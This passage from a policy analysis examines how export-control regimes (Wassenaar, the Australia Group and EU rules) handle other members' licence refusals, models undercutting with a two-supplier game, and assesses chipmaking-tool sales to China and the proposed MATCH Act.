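There is little public evidence on whether members report the refusals they should. The confidentiality rule covers the notifications, members' use of them and any discussion among members. Outsiders cannot compare a government's reports with its licensing decisions, and the Initial Elements do not assign anyone to audit the reports.

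Members also have some difficulty checking one another, because a government that has failed to report looks the same to the others as one with nothing to report. They would notice a missing report mainly by accident, for example when a company complained that a foreign competitor had made a sale that the company's own government had refused to allow.

In GAO's 2002 count, still the most useful figure available, three countries accounted for two-thirds of the refusals reported across all four regimes. This does not prove that the other countries broke the rules, but it means that a licensing officer in 2002 would have learned a lot about a few governments' refusals and very little about those of the rest.

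## Undercutting: Wassenaar's notice and the Australia Group's consultations

Even if a denial notification names the buyer and reaches another government in time, that government can still approve the sale. Under paragraph II.4 of the Wassenaar Arrangement's Initial Elements, a notification "will not impose an obligation on other Participating States to deny similar transfers". A government that undercuts a refusal by approving an essentially identical sale only has to tell the other members afterwards. In the three other supplier regimes, members have promised to consult the refusing government before approving such a sale.

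### The undercut notice

A government must send its undercut notice to all other members, preferably within 30 days of approving the licence and no later than 60. The duty covers only refusals from the previous three years for items on the Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists.

Suppose one member refuses to sell a machine on the Sensitive List to a Chinese chipmaker on 12 January 2027, and a second member approves the same sale on 30 March. The second government should send its notice by 29 April and must send it by 29 May. The Initial Elements do not require it to delay the sale in the meantime. If the chipmaker waited until February 2030 to try to buy from the second country, that government would not have to send a notice, because the refusal would be more than three years old.

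Lithography machines are basic items, so a government that undercuts a refusal to sell one does not have to tell anyone.

The Initial Elements do not define "essentially identical", so a government that did not want to report an undercut could treat a transaction as new because it involved a slightly different model or a sister company of the refused buyer. Other members would have trouble proving otherwise because they receive figures on approved exports of sensitive items only twice a year. American officials said these figures were too aggregated to reveal undercuts or recipients, according to GAO's *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002).

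Still, a government may hesitate to approve a sale if it must tell 41 others that it has ignored a refusal. The notice also gives the refusing government a chance to protest, possibly before the goods ship.

### The Australia Group's consultation rule

The Australia Group coordinates export controls on chemical and biological items. It began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, and now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. Like Wassenaar, it imposes no legally binding obligations.

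Australia Group members have agreed to what they call a "no undercut policy". Under the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), if one member has refused an export, another will license an essentially identical one only after consulting the first. The duty to consult ends if the refusal has expired or the refusing government has rescinded it.

Suppose one member refuses to let a company sell a fermenter to a research institute. Fermenters can grow microbes for vaccines or for weapons. The institute orders a similar fermenter from a company in a second member country. Before approving the sale, the second government must ask the first about its refusal. The first might explain that the institute's stated purpose is false, or that it shares an address with a weapons laboratory. The second government then decides for itself whether to approve the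 sale.

Despite the rule's name, the second government can therefore approve the sale after hearing the first government's objection. The guidelines describe the decision to transfer as the "sole and sovereign judgment" of the exporting government, which is much the same freedom that Wassenaar's members have under paragraph II.3.

The Australia Group defines "essentially identical" more precisely than Wassenaar does. The term means the same substance for chemicals and biological agents, and "the same or similar specifications and performance" for equipment. The goods must also be going to the same consignee (recipient), so a buyer could avoid the rule by having a different trading company receive the second order. Read literally, the definition also would not cover a much better machine than the one refused, although selling it would do more harm.

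Refusals under catch-all controls do not trigger the Australia Group's consultation rule. The Group encourages members to exchange information about these refusals, but a second government can approve the sale of an unlisted item without consulting anyone. If Wassenaar's members copied the rule, it would not cover a refusal based only on who the buyer was.

These terms date from June 2015. The consultation rule was still among the members' commitments in June 2025, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025). After its plenary the next month, the Australia Group (2025) reported that members had "progressed revisions" to key policies, but it did not name them.

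### Nuclear and missile suppliers, and the EU

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime also expect members to consult before approving an export that another member has refused. How well this works depends partly on how soon members learn of a refusal. In 2002 the nuclear group sent reports of refusals electronically in an average of two days, while the Australia Group delivered them weekly on paper and the missile regime could take 30 days. The chair of one regime told GAO that even a month's delay gave a buyer more than enough time to find another source.

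EU governments have a more detailed duty, and theirs is legally binding. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* (2016) reproduces the articles of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use regulation. Before deciding on any licence, an authority must examine the valid refusals of other EU governments. If it finds one for an essentially identical transaction, it must consult the government that refused.

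That government has ten working days to confirm that the two transactions are essentially identical. If it doesn't reply, they are treated as not essentially identical. The governments can extend this period by up to 30 working days. If the second government then approves the sale, it must notify all the other governments and the Commission and explain its decision.

The EU's definition requires the same "end-user or consignee", so a factory cannot escape the rule by ordering through a new trading company. The duty also covers refusals of unlisted items under the EU's catch-all control. It applies to the EU's additional chipmaking entries too, because the EU put them in the same annex as the rest of its common list.

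| | Wassenaar | Australia Group | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the second government must act | Within 60 days after approval | Before approval | Before approval |
| Items covered | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | The Group's control lists | The EU list and items refused under the catch-all control |
| Test for the same buyer | Undefined | Same consignee | Same end user or consignee |
| How long a refusal counts | Three years | Until it expires or the government rescinds it | Until the government revokes it, with a review every three years |
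| Who decides on the second sale | The second government | The second government | The second government |

EU law also contains a narrow export veto. If a company applies for an individual licence in one EU country for goods located in another, the first government must consult the second, whose objection is binding. A German company that wanted to ship a listed machine to China from a Dutch warehouse would need both the German and Dutch governments to agree. The veto does not normally apply to exports to a short list of close partners, which includes Japan and the United States.

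An EU government keeps the final decision on licences for goods located in its own territory. Another government that fears for its essential security interests can ask it to refuse or withdraw a licence, but the consultations that follow are non-binding and must end within ten working days.

The European Commission (2026) has begun an overall evaluation of the regulation, so these terms may change.

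### A game with two suppliers

A simple game shows why a government might undercut a refusal even when it would prefer that nobody sold. Two countries, A and B, make the same tool, and a buyer in a third country wants it. A sale earns the seller 40, which A and B split if both sell. Each supplier country loses 30 in security if the buyer gets the tool from anyone. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B refuses | B sells |
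|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A 0, B 0 | A −30, B 10 |
| **A sells** | A 10, B −30 | A −10, B −10 |

If A refuses, B earns 40 and loses 30 by selling, a net gain of 10, and gets 0 by refusing. If A sells, B loses 30 either way, but selling earns it half the sale, or 20, so it ends at −10 instead of −30. B therefore does better by selling whatever A does, and the same is true for A. Both sell and end at −10, although both would have ended at 0 if they had refused.

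More generally, let V be the value of the sale and L the loss to each supplier. A supplier gains by selling when the other refuses if V − L is above zero, and both are worse off selling than refusing if V/2 − L is below zero. The suppliers therefore face this dilemma whenever L is between V/2 and V, here between 20 and 40.

The following table shows what B would do under each rule once A has refused:

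| Rule | B's result if it sells | B's result if it refuses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | B sells |
| Late undercut notice | 10, minus any diplomatic cost | 0 | B sells unless the cost exceeds 10 |
| Consultation that raises B's perceived loss to 45 | −5 | 0 | B refuses |
| Binding no-undercut rule | Not permitted | 0 | B refuses, if it obeys the rule |
| Export veto | A blocks the sale | 0 | No sale |

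The notice comes too late to change the value of the sale or the harm it does. It can deter B only if B expects to suffer consequences when the sale is found out. For example, A might protest or stop refusing such orders itself.

Suppose similar orders arrive regularly and A responds to one undercut by selling from then on. B gains 10 now but gets −10 in every later round, when it could have had 0. If B values each round at δ times the one before, undercutting does not pay when 10δ/(1 − δ) is at least 10, which requires δ to be at least one half. A government that cares reasonably about future orders would therefore refuse to undercut. But A can respond only if it learns of the sale, and Wassenaar does not require B to report it for basic items.

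**Consultation.** A may have refused because its intelligence put the loss at 45. If A shares that intelligence and B believes it, B will also refuse, because it would lose 5 by selling. The evidence has to raise B's estimate of the loss above 40, the full value of the sale, since at 38 B would still gain 2 by selling.

A also has to keep refusing. If B expected A to sell after all, B would rather share the sale and end at −25 than refuse and end at −45. A's formal refusal gives B some assurance, but A could reverse it.

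Under a binding no-undercut rule, A's refusal also stops B, so A no longer loses the sale to a competitor by refusing. Each supplier does at least as well by refusing as by selling, whatever the other intends. B is still tempted to break the rule, however, because it could gain 10 by doing so. The rule also does not help if B approves and ships the tool before A has refused.

With an export veto, A would block B's sale because it would cost A 30, and B would block A's for the same reason. The result is the same as under an effective binding rule, but a government can use a veto without having received an order, so even a country that does not make the tool could stop the sale.

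None of these rules helps if a third supplier outside the group sells the tool. A and B then lose 30 whether or not they sell, and if they refuse, they also give up the revenue.

The game also assumes that both governments see roughly the same danger. If B puts its loss at only 5, it would gain 35 by selling alone and 15 by sharing the sale, so it would prefer either to joint refusal. A binding rule would make B worse off, so it would have no reason to accept one. This case is closer to the disagreement among Wassenaar's members over China's chip industry.

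In 1998 the United States refused to let Emcore supply the institute in Hebei. A consultation rule covering the machine would have required Germany to hear the American case before approving Aixtron's sale. Germany might have changed its mind, but if it saw little danger in the sale, the United States would have needed strong evidence about that particular institute to persuade it. The rule would not have applied to SMIC's order for a mask-making machine, because SMIC cancelled the American order before the United States had refused a licence.

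### How the Australia Group's rule has worked

Members keep the refusals they share strictly confidential, as Brockmann notes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many consultations have taken place or how often a government approved the sale anyway. Most of the available evidence on compliance dates back to GAO's 2002 study.

GAO found that the United States had failed to report 27 refusals of items on the Australia Group's lists since 1996. The buyers were in countries such as China, India and Syria, and 15 of the refusals concerned chemicals that could be used to make toxic agents. If another member had received the same orders, it would not have known to consult the United States.

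The State Department replied that it had not needed to report these refusals because the government had made them for reasons unrelated to chemical and biological weapons. The Group's secretariat disagreed and wanted members to report every refusal of a listed item. American officials also had documents showing that they had reviewed 13 of the cases for chemical and biological weapons risks, and they could not explain why they had not reported those.

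The disagreement affects which refusals the consultation rule covers. The 2015 guidelines apply it to other members' refusals, without mentioning the reasons for them. But the Australia Group's secretariat, in a later chapter for a World Trade Organization handbook, describes it as covering refusals made to prevent chemical and biological proliferation. On that narrower reading, a government that refused a sale for another reason could not expect others to consult it.

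Other countries may have reported less than the United States. Across the four regimes, the share of members that had never reported a refusal ranged from 45% to 65%, though some may have had nothing to report. None of the three regimes with a consultation rule told members about approved exports, so a government could not easily discover that another had skipped the consultation. A State Department official said members were "self-policing" and that the policy rested on trust. In May 2002 the United States proposed that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group report their approvals, but members worried about revealing companies' commercial information.

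The Australia Group seems to have had some success. Non-proliferation experts told GAO that it might have raised the cost of building an offensive chemical weapons capability by eliminating some suppliers. The common control lists, licensing and the consultation rule probably all contributed, and nobody has separated their effects.

All Australia Group members belong to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, so they agree that a buyer making such weapons should get nothing. They may still disagree about whether a particular buyer is making them. Consultation is well suited to resolving that disagreement because one government may have evidence that the other lacks. It is much less likely to settle a dispute over whether a country should have an advanced chip industry.

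The members also have similar political interests. According to Brockmann, the Australia Group is the only one of the four regimes without Russia and has been the most consistent in agreeing changes to its lists, but he finds no major reform of the group in the past ten years. Still, it can discuss some subjects that Wassenaar cannot. At its June 2026 plenary, the Australia Group (2026) discussed concerns about chemical and biological proliferation involving Russia, Iran and North Korea.

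Refusals are also rare. The Group's secretariat says members refuse an export only when they have a particular concern about diversion to weapons, and that the controls have a minimal effect on trade. For all dual-use goods in the EU, the European Commission counted 487 refusals in 2024 against 18,549 individual licences, or roughly one for every 38. Officials can manage consultations when there are so few cases.

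A policy of denying a technology to a whole country could produce many more refusals at first, and governments would consult repeatedly about the same disagreement. Later, companies might stop applying for licences they expected their government to refuse. Formal refusals would then fall, and a supplier in another country could take the orders without any duty to consult. A consultation rule works best for occasional refusals of suspicious buyers and does little to support a blanket policy.

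### Attempts to strengthen Wassenaar's rule

Wassenaar's founders knew of the missile regime's consultation rule and chose not to copy it. The United States returned to the subject a few years later.

In 1999 the members reviewed how the Arrangement was working. They made more than 150 proposals, some meant to make exporting governments more accountable, and narrowed these to about 50. The Arms Control Association's *Wassenaar Members Remain Divided on Arrangement's Scope* reports that a few countries frustrated most members' efforts to strengthen the regime at the plenary that December. Russia was the most resistant. An American official said things would have been "a lot different" under majority voting.

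In April 2000 John Holum, who had led the American delegation, told the Senate that the United States still wanted "some form of a no-undercut provision for dual use denials". In his statement, published in the US Department of State's *State Dept.'s Holum on Multilateral Export Controls* (2000), he did not specify whether this meant a duty to consult or a ban. He called the American goals "ambitious, but attainable". According to the department's summary, the United States also wanted undercut notices to cover more items.

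Neither proposal succeeded. GAO found in 2002 that Wassenaar still did not require members to consult, and the 2015 edition of the Initial Elements still limited the undercut notice to the two stricter lists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) describes Wassenaar as having no rule against undercutting, although it wrongly suggests that CoCom had no export veto.

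It isn't clear from these accounts which governments opposed a no-undercut provision, but Russia is a likely candidate. Experts told GAO that Russia had blocked agreement on several issues in the regimes it belonged to, including an attempt to put more information in denial notifications. When the United States and Britain proposed wider reporting of arms exports, Russia complained that the aim was to deny it markets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Still Impede Wassenaar Export Control Regime at Plenary*.

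But France joined Russia in blocking that proposal. On another occasion, France argued that members should improve the existing reporting before adding to it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Little Progress at Wassenaar Export Control Regime Plenary*. During the founding negotiations, the United States had also resisted a rule against undercutting in arms sales. State and Commerce officials later told GAO that consensus sometimes served American interests because it let Washington block proposals it disliked.

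Holum did not want to bring back the export veto. He told the senators that the allies would never agree to one. He also said it could harm American companies, since officials might have to consult as many as 33 governments before each sale, while competitors outside the regime could respond to buyers faster. He saw no advantage in letting countries with less advanced industries decide what American companies could sell.

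### Would a stronger rule help Russia?

Any stronger rule would apply to Russia's objections as well as to those of the United States. The clearest danger is that Russia could use the rule to hinder sales to Taiwan, which is outside the Arrangement and buys large amounts of chipmaking equipment. How much power Russia gained would depend on the rule.

With an export veto, Russia could block a Dutch or Japanese company from selling a listed machine to a Taiwanese chipmaker, without needing a competing order or evidence of military use. It could offer to veto sales as a favour to China, or threaten vetoes until other governments relaxed their controls on Russia. It could block sales to Israel and Singapore in the same way. Even an unused veto would slow trade. EU governments license a significant volume of exports to Taiwan through global licences, each covering many shipments, and these would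 have to be broken up for case-by-case review.

The other members could ignore a Russian veto, as CoCom's members occasionally invoked the national interest to ignore a refusal. But if they did so regularly, Russia and others would ignore their vetoes. The objection is therefore convincing as it applies to the veto.

It is weaker against a binding no-undercut rule. Russia could use the rule only after refusing an essentially identical sale to the same buyer, and a Taiwanese chipmaker is unlikely to order its most advanced machines from a Russian company. Russia could try to stage a refusal, however. A Russian trading company might apply to export a machine it did not have, so that Moscow could refuse the licence and bind the other members. Members could guard against this by counting a refusal only if the buyer had placed a genuine order, but no Wassenaar body has the authority to judge which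 orders are genuine.

Russia would have more influence over goods its own companies make. For example, it could refuse a real order from a buyer in Israel and forbid other members to accept it.

In return, Russia would have to respect other members' refusals, but its fuel shipment to India's Tarapur reactors suggests it might not. Without enforcement, a binding rule would restrain governments that keep their promises more than those that don't. This seems a more serious problem than sham refusals.

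A consultation rule would give Russia the least power, because Russia could object to a sale but the exporting government would still decide. Russia already belongs to the missile and nuclear regimes, which both have such a rule, so its membership in Wassenaar does not make consultation impossible.

Russia could still misuse the process. The Australia Group's guidelines set no deadline for a consultation, so a hostile government could delay its answers while a buyer waited. The EU's ten-day limit, under which silence counts as a "no", would largely solve this. Stopping Russia from learning about the pending sale would be harder, since a government can hardly consult about a transaction without describing it. A member that distrusted Russia might disclose very little, which would make the consultation unlikely to change either side's mind.

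All 42 members would have to agree to any of these rules, and Russia would probably block one that other governments intended to use against its partners. An agreement among fewer members is more realistic. According to CSIS, "Wassenaar minus one" became a central idea in the EU in May 2024, when ministers considered letting EU states adopt controls that Russia had vetoed. That proposal concerned the control lists, but governments could take the same approach to undercutting.

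The EU already has some experience of consulting a non-member government. For exports from Northern Ireland, where the EU regulation still applies, British officials can look up EU refusals of essentially identical transactions through a secure system and consult the governments that issued the refusals. Japan, South Korea and the United States could negotiate similar access for an agreed set of chipmaking tools. Their agreement could include the Australia Group's promise to consult, along with the EU's deadlines and coverage of unlisted goods.

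Without Russia, such a group could also consider a binding rule or a veto. Its smaller members would then worry about one-sided American pressure, the same concern that led governments to reject prior review in the 1990s.

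## Which features matter for chipmaking tools

A smaller agreement on chipmaking tools would depend mainly on the governments of the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Five companies in these countries make 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. A rule against undercutting would matter for the machines where these companies compete closely, but it would make almost no difference in the steps of chipmaking where they hardly compete.

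### Who makes what

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography machines print the pattern for each layer, deposition tools add films of material, etching tools remove parts of those films, and inspection tools look for defects. The table lists the largest suppliers for each step.

| Step | Main suppliers | Can a refused buyer turn to another country? |
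|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | No |
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) | Sometimes, mostly for older machines |
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Often |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Often |
| Inspection | KLA and Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | For some tools |

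ASML has about 83% of the lithography market. Canon and Nikon sell many machines for older chips, but only ASML sells EUV machines. *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes EUV machines as essential for leading-edge processors.

The suppliers also depend on one another. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only source of ASML's optics. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to the US Congress, McGuire (2025) said that advanced machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron contain parts that only American companies make. McGuire, who had helped develop American export controls at the White House and the State Department, was arguing for stricter controls.

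### Where undercutting is possible

A government can undercut another's refusal only if its own companies make a machine that does the same job well enough for the buyer. No company outside the Netherlands makes EUV machines, so no other government can undercut a Dutch refusal to license one. Undercut notices, consultation and even a binding no-undercut rule would therefore do almost nothing for EUV. These measures can matter only for tools that companies in at least two member countries make.

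These features also matter less once a country outside the group can make the tool. Chinese toolmakers increased their share of their home market from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, mainly in steps other than lithography. But McGuire estimates that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing more advanced than the 90-nanometre (nm) generation of chips, which first went on sale in 2004.

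Governments can stop a fab from making a particular chip by denying it just one step, because it needs them all. The easiest step to deny is the one with the fewest suppliers. For chips at 5 nm and below, that is EUV lithography, and most of the denial has come from the Dutch refusal alone. McGuire reports that China still could not make such chips at scale in late 2025. The House committee is less confident that the barrier will hold, because ASML's best DUV machines can make 5 nm chips, though more of them are defective.

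SMIC has made 7 nm chips without EUV. The step with the fewest suppliers for these chips is immersion lithography, the most advanced kind of DUV. Only Dutch and Japanese companies make immersion machines, so their two governments could together prevent China from importing new 7 nm capacity, whatever the United States did about etching tools. A no-undercut rule for this step would apply mainly between the Netherlands and Japan.

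Controls can also change the number of suppliers. Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of some markets that American companies dominated, because developing a rival product would have cost billions of dollars for a small share of sales. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* argues that American controls could have made the investment worthwhile by keeping American competitors out of China.

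### Sales to China since October 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the tools needed to make advanced chips, including processors at 16/14 nm or below. It also barred Americans from supporting the fabs that make these chips. The US government worried that suppliers in other countries would make the sales its controls had stopped, which is known as backfilling.

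The House committee obtained sales figures from all five toolmakers. The table counts a company as "restricted" if it was on one of three US government lists at the time of the sale. The approximate figures for 2022 are calculated from the percentage changes the committee published.

| | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Five toolmakers' sales to China | About $23 billion | $38 billion |
| China's share of their worldwide revenue | About 25% | 39% |
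| China's share of ASML's immersion machines, by number | 26% | 70% |
| Three American toolmakers' sales to restricted companies | About $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies | Less than $1.4 billion | $4.2 billion |

American companies lost about $1 billion in annual sales to restricted buyers, while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained more than $2.8 billion. The committee concluded that American controls had created an "unlevel playing field".

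Much of the increase was probably not backfilling. ASML accounted for $2.98 billion of the 2024 total, and the committee acknowledges that no American company seriously competes with it in lithography. Those orders could not have been ones that an American company had refused. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is better evidence of backfilling, because the company sells the same kinds of tools as Applied Materials and Lam.

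The group of restricted buyers also grew. The United States put YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, on its Entity List in December 2022, so sales to YMTC count towards the 2024 figure but barely towards the 2022 figure. Chinese demand was rising too. The committee's percentages imply that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's total sales to China more than doubled over the two years, which would have raised their sales to restricted companies even if those companies had bought the same share.

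American companies found other Chinese customers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to buyers that were already restricted fell by $900 million, but its sales to all the companies that were on the American lists by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that some newer buyers were acting for restricted ones. Allied governments could not have stopped this by respecting American refusals, because the United States had not yet refused any sales to the newer buyers.

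The United States licensed some exports of chipmaking tools to SMIC and its affiliates, probably for older chips. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply them. US officials approved 110, denied 22, and left the rest pending or returned them without a decision.

### Backfilling or stockpiling?

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, used customs data to estimate how American controls affected other countries' exports. The data covered monthly exports from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia between January 2017 and August 2024. The paper compared the change in exports of controlled products to China with the changes in exports of the same products to other countries and in exports of uncontrolled chip-related products to China.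 This removes worldwide trends in each product and general trends in trade with China from the estimate.

The controls raised other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. The estimated increase was 139% for the EU, 94% for Singapore and 65% for Japan. Taiwan's exports fell by 38%, which the paper attributes to its close ties with the American chip industry. Customs data record where a machine was shipped from, not who owns the factory, so Singapore's increase may include sales by American companies' subsidiaries.

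The method assumes that, without the controls, exports of controlled tools to China would have followed the same path as the comparison groups. This might be wrong if China's fab-building programme happened to need those particular tools. Allowing for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products reduced the estimated increase to about 37%, which was still statistically significant.

However, the study found no significant change in American exports of equipment. This fits poorly with a simple account of backfilling, in which foreign companies pick up the orders that American companies lose. One explanation is that the study left out controls on named companies, and the House committee found that American sales to those companies had fallen. American toolmakers apparently replaced the restricted customers, while most of the growth in Chinese purchases went to Europe and Japan.

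Chinese fabs may also have been stockpiling machines before they lost access to them. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls during 2023. Other countries' equipment exports rose by 28% after the American measures of October 2022 but by 74% after those of November 2023, when buyers had more reason to expect further restrictions. Bonnet and colleagues name fear of further restrictions as a likely cause, but their estimates do not separate stockpiling from backfilling.

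Backfilling should raise foreign companies' sales of tools that American companies also make, for as long as the American controls last. Stockpiling should raise sales of whatever tools the buyer expects to lose access to next, and those sales should then fall.

ASML's sales to China look more like stockpiling than a replacement for American sales, since no American company makes a competing machine. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three most advanced immersion lithography models. In 2024, Chinese orders for two of them dropped to zero, while orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled.

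China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen. It was 36% in 2024 and nearly a third in 2025, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), which cites Politico. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December, puts it at about a fifth. One would expect a fall after a period of stockpiling, although growing sales elsewhere would also reduce China's share.

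The best evidence of backfilling therefore concerns Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted fabs. These sales reveal a gap in the controls, but a much smaller one than the total growth in Dutch and Japanese sales suggests.

### How the three countries' controls differ

The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 apply to listed tools, whoever the buyer is. McGuire considers them aligned with the American controls that cover China as a whole. The differences are in how the three governments treat particular buyers and what happens after a sale:

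| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced tools, for any buyer in China | Restricted | Restricted in a similar way |
| Ordinary tools for advanced fabs | Blocked | Mostly allowed, with limits on certain advanced tools |
| Servicing at advanced fabs | Americans may not provide it without a licence | Largely allowed |
| Components for Chinese toolmakers | Blocked for most of these companies | Allowed, unless specially designed for a tool restricted for all of China |

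Ordinary tools matter because an advanced fab uses many of them. Cleaning, etching and deposition tools that work for both old and new chips are called "node-agnostic", and the United States controls them mainly based on who is buying.

Servicing may matter even more. Allied companies keep engineers at advanced Chinese fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. If so, ending the service contracts would reduce China's existing capacity, whereas stopping new sales only limits its growth.

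The governments also differ in their starting point for licensing decisions. The United States applies a presumption of denial to many companies on its Entity List, but for SMIC in 2020 the presumption covered only tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. Dutch and Japanese rules name no country, so they set no published presumption against China.

Dutch law also gives exporters less responsibility for unlisted goods than the law of many other EU countries. EU governments may require a licence when an exporter merely has grounds to suspect a military or other prohibited use. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), 15 have done so in full, but the Netherlands and Germany are among the 11 that have not.

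### Why a consultation rule would miss the gap

Suppose the United States refuses to let Lam sell an ordinary etching tool to one of SMIC's advanced fabs. The tool is not on any common list, and the United States refuses because of the buyer. SMIC then orders a similar tool from Tokyo Electron.

Even if Wassenaar had copied the Australia Group's rule, Japan would not have to consult the United States, because the rule leaves out refusals under catch-all controls. The EU's version covers those refusals but would not help much either. Consultation begins when a company applies for a licence, and the company will not apply if Japan does not require a licence for this tool and this fab.

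The rule applies even less to servicing, because an engineer who repairs a machine already in China may not be exporting anything. The governments would have to require licences for the same buyers and activities before a duty to consult could help close these gaps.

Consultation would be more useful for listed tools that both American and Japanese companies make. The 1998 sale of a German deposition machine to the Hebei institute was such a case. But the three governments' policies are now closest on these tools, so consultation would mostly settle disputes about individual orders.

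### What the missing features would have changed

Naming China as a target in Wassenaar's founding document would have changed little for EUV machines, because the Netherlands already refuses to supply them to China. It might have made cooperation harder, since CSIS reports that European governments are wary of controls that explicitly target China.

A shared list of Chinese fabs would have done more, because the main differences concern named buyers. But such a list goes out of date quickly. Five restricted companies were leading customers of every toolmaker, and the United States added three of them to its lists only in December 2024. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, an argument for new legislation from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, favours controls on all of China because buyers can evade company lists through front companies. Those controls would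 also stop sales to fabs with no known military customers.

**A shared licensing policy** would have made the biggest difference. If Japan and the Netherlands had required licences, with a presumption of denial, for everything shipped to the fabs on the American lists, they could have stopped most of the $4.2 billion in sales to restricted companies in 2024. Tokyo Electron could not have replaced American suppliers at those fabs, and ASML would have lost sales that no competitor could take.

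The benefit of a shared policy depends on what the policy is. If the governments had copied the policy the United States applied to SMIC between 2021 and 2024, they would have approved many of the same sales. Paragraph II.3 of the Wassenaar Arrangement would not have prevented a stricter policy.

**Early notice** of each American refusal would have added little to what Japan knew, because the public Entity List already showed that Washington objected to SMIC and YMTC. Notice would have been more valuable for suspected front companies not yet on the list, if the United States had been willing to share its suspicions. But American toolmakers were also selling to those companies at the time.

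Consultation could have helped with individual orders for listed etching, deposition and inspection tools, but not with the other gaps. Even a binding no-undercut rule would have had the same limits, although the refusing government would have had the final decision on orders the rule covered.

If the Wassenaar Arrangement had CoCom's veto over members' exports, the United States could have blocked the planned EUV sale to SMIC in 2018 without months of lobbying, but the machine did not reach China even without a veto. A veto could have mattered more for older immersion machines. China bought about 90 of them in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

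Even with a veto, the United States would first have needed every member, including Russia, to agree to add any older machines that were not on the common list. It would also have had to explain why it was vetoing Dutch sales while its own three toolmakers sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024, compared with ASML's $11.5 billion. Other CoCom members had made the same complaint about American computers.

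For chipmaking tools, the lack of a rule against undercutting other members' export denials matters less than the lack of a common policy on named fabs, servicing and components. Each member's power to veto changes to the control list also matters for the newest machines.

### From diplomacy to American law

The United States has tried to build a common policy outside Wassenaar. In September 2024 it introduced a licence exception for exports of certain emerging technologies to countries with equivalent controls, which gave allies a commercial reason to match its rules. According to CSIS, 11 countries had adopted or announced such controls, and the Netherlands and Japan expanded theirs within two days of the American announcement. Some experts favour going further and setting up small regimes of leading technology producers.

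When diplomacy fails, the United States can use its foreign direct product rule, which extends American licensing to goods made abroad with US technology or software. In December 2024 it applied a broad version of the rule to chipmaking tools. The rule now covers a foreign-made tool if it contains any American content or a single chip made with American technology, which in practice includes every complex tool.

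This is a much stronger legal claim than the 25% rule on American content, which did not cover the EUV machine for SMIC. The new rule also closed a loophole that let overseas subsidiaries of American and allied toolmakers sell some equipment to restricted Chinese fabs without a licence.

The rule exempts 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, so it covers tools made in South Korea, Malaysia and Israel but not tools shipped from the two countries whose controls matter most. McGuire sees signs that the rule works, because American toolmakers' sales to restricted fabs slowed in the three months after it took effect. This evidence is weak, because the United States added several large buyers to the Entity List at the same time, which could also have slowed sales.

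McGuire recommends suspending the exemption for each ally until that ally fully matches American controls. The Commerce Department could do this under its existing powers, but a bill before Congress would require it to act. Members introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

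The bill has two main parts. One would ban sales of immersion lithography machines to any buyer in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. The original text would also have banned such sales of certain low-temperature etching tools, but an amendment removed that ban. The other part names five Chinese chip companies: CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, says this part would cut all their facilities off from foreign equipment, servicing and technical support.

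Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. A 90-day waiver would be available if four US departments certified that negotiations were making real progress.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, sees the deadline as a way to solve a coordination problem (CNAS 2026). Even allies that share American concerns do not want to be the first to leave the Chinese market. If everyone expects the others to leave too, no company loses orders to an allied competitor. This is the same dilemma as in the two-supplier game, except that an American penalty replaces an agreed rule. This reasoning holds only if the allies would prefer a joint refusal, and they have not accepted one for older machines.

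The bill would supply much of what Wassenaar lacks by naming a target, setting a common licensing policy, and covering servicing. The foreign direct product rule would give the United States something close to a veto over allied companies' exports. Allies would have no equivalent, so the Netherlands could not use the rule to stop Applied Materials from selling to China.

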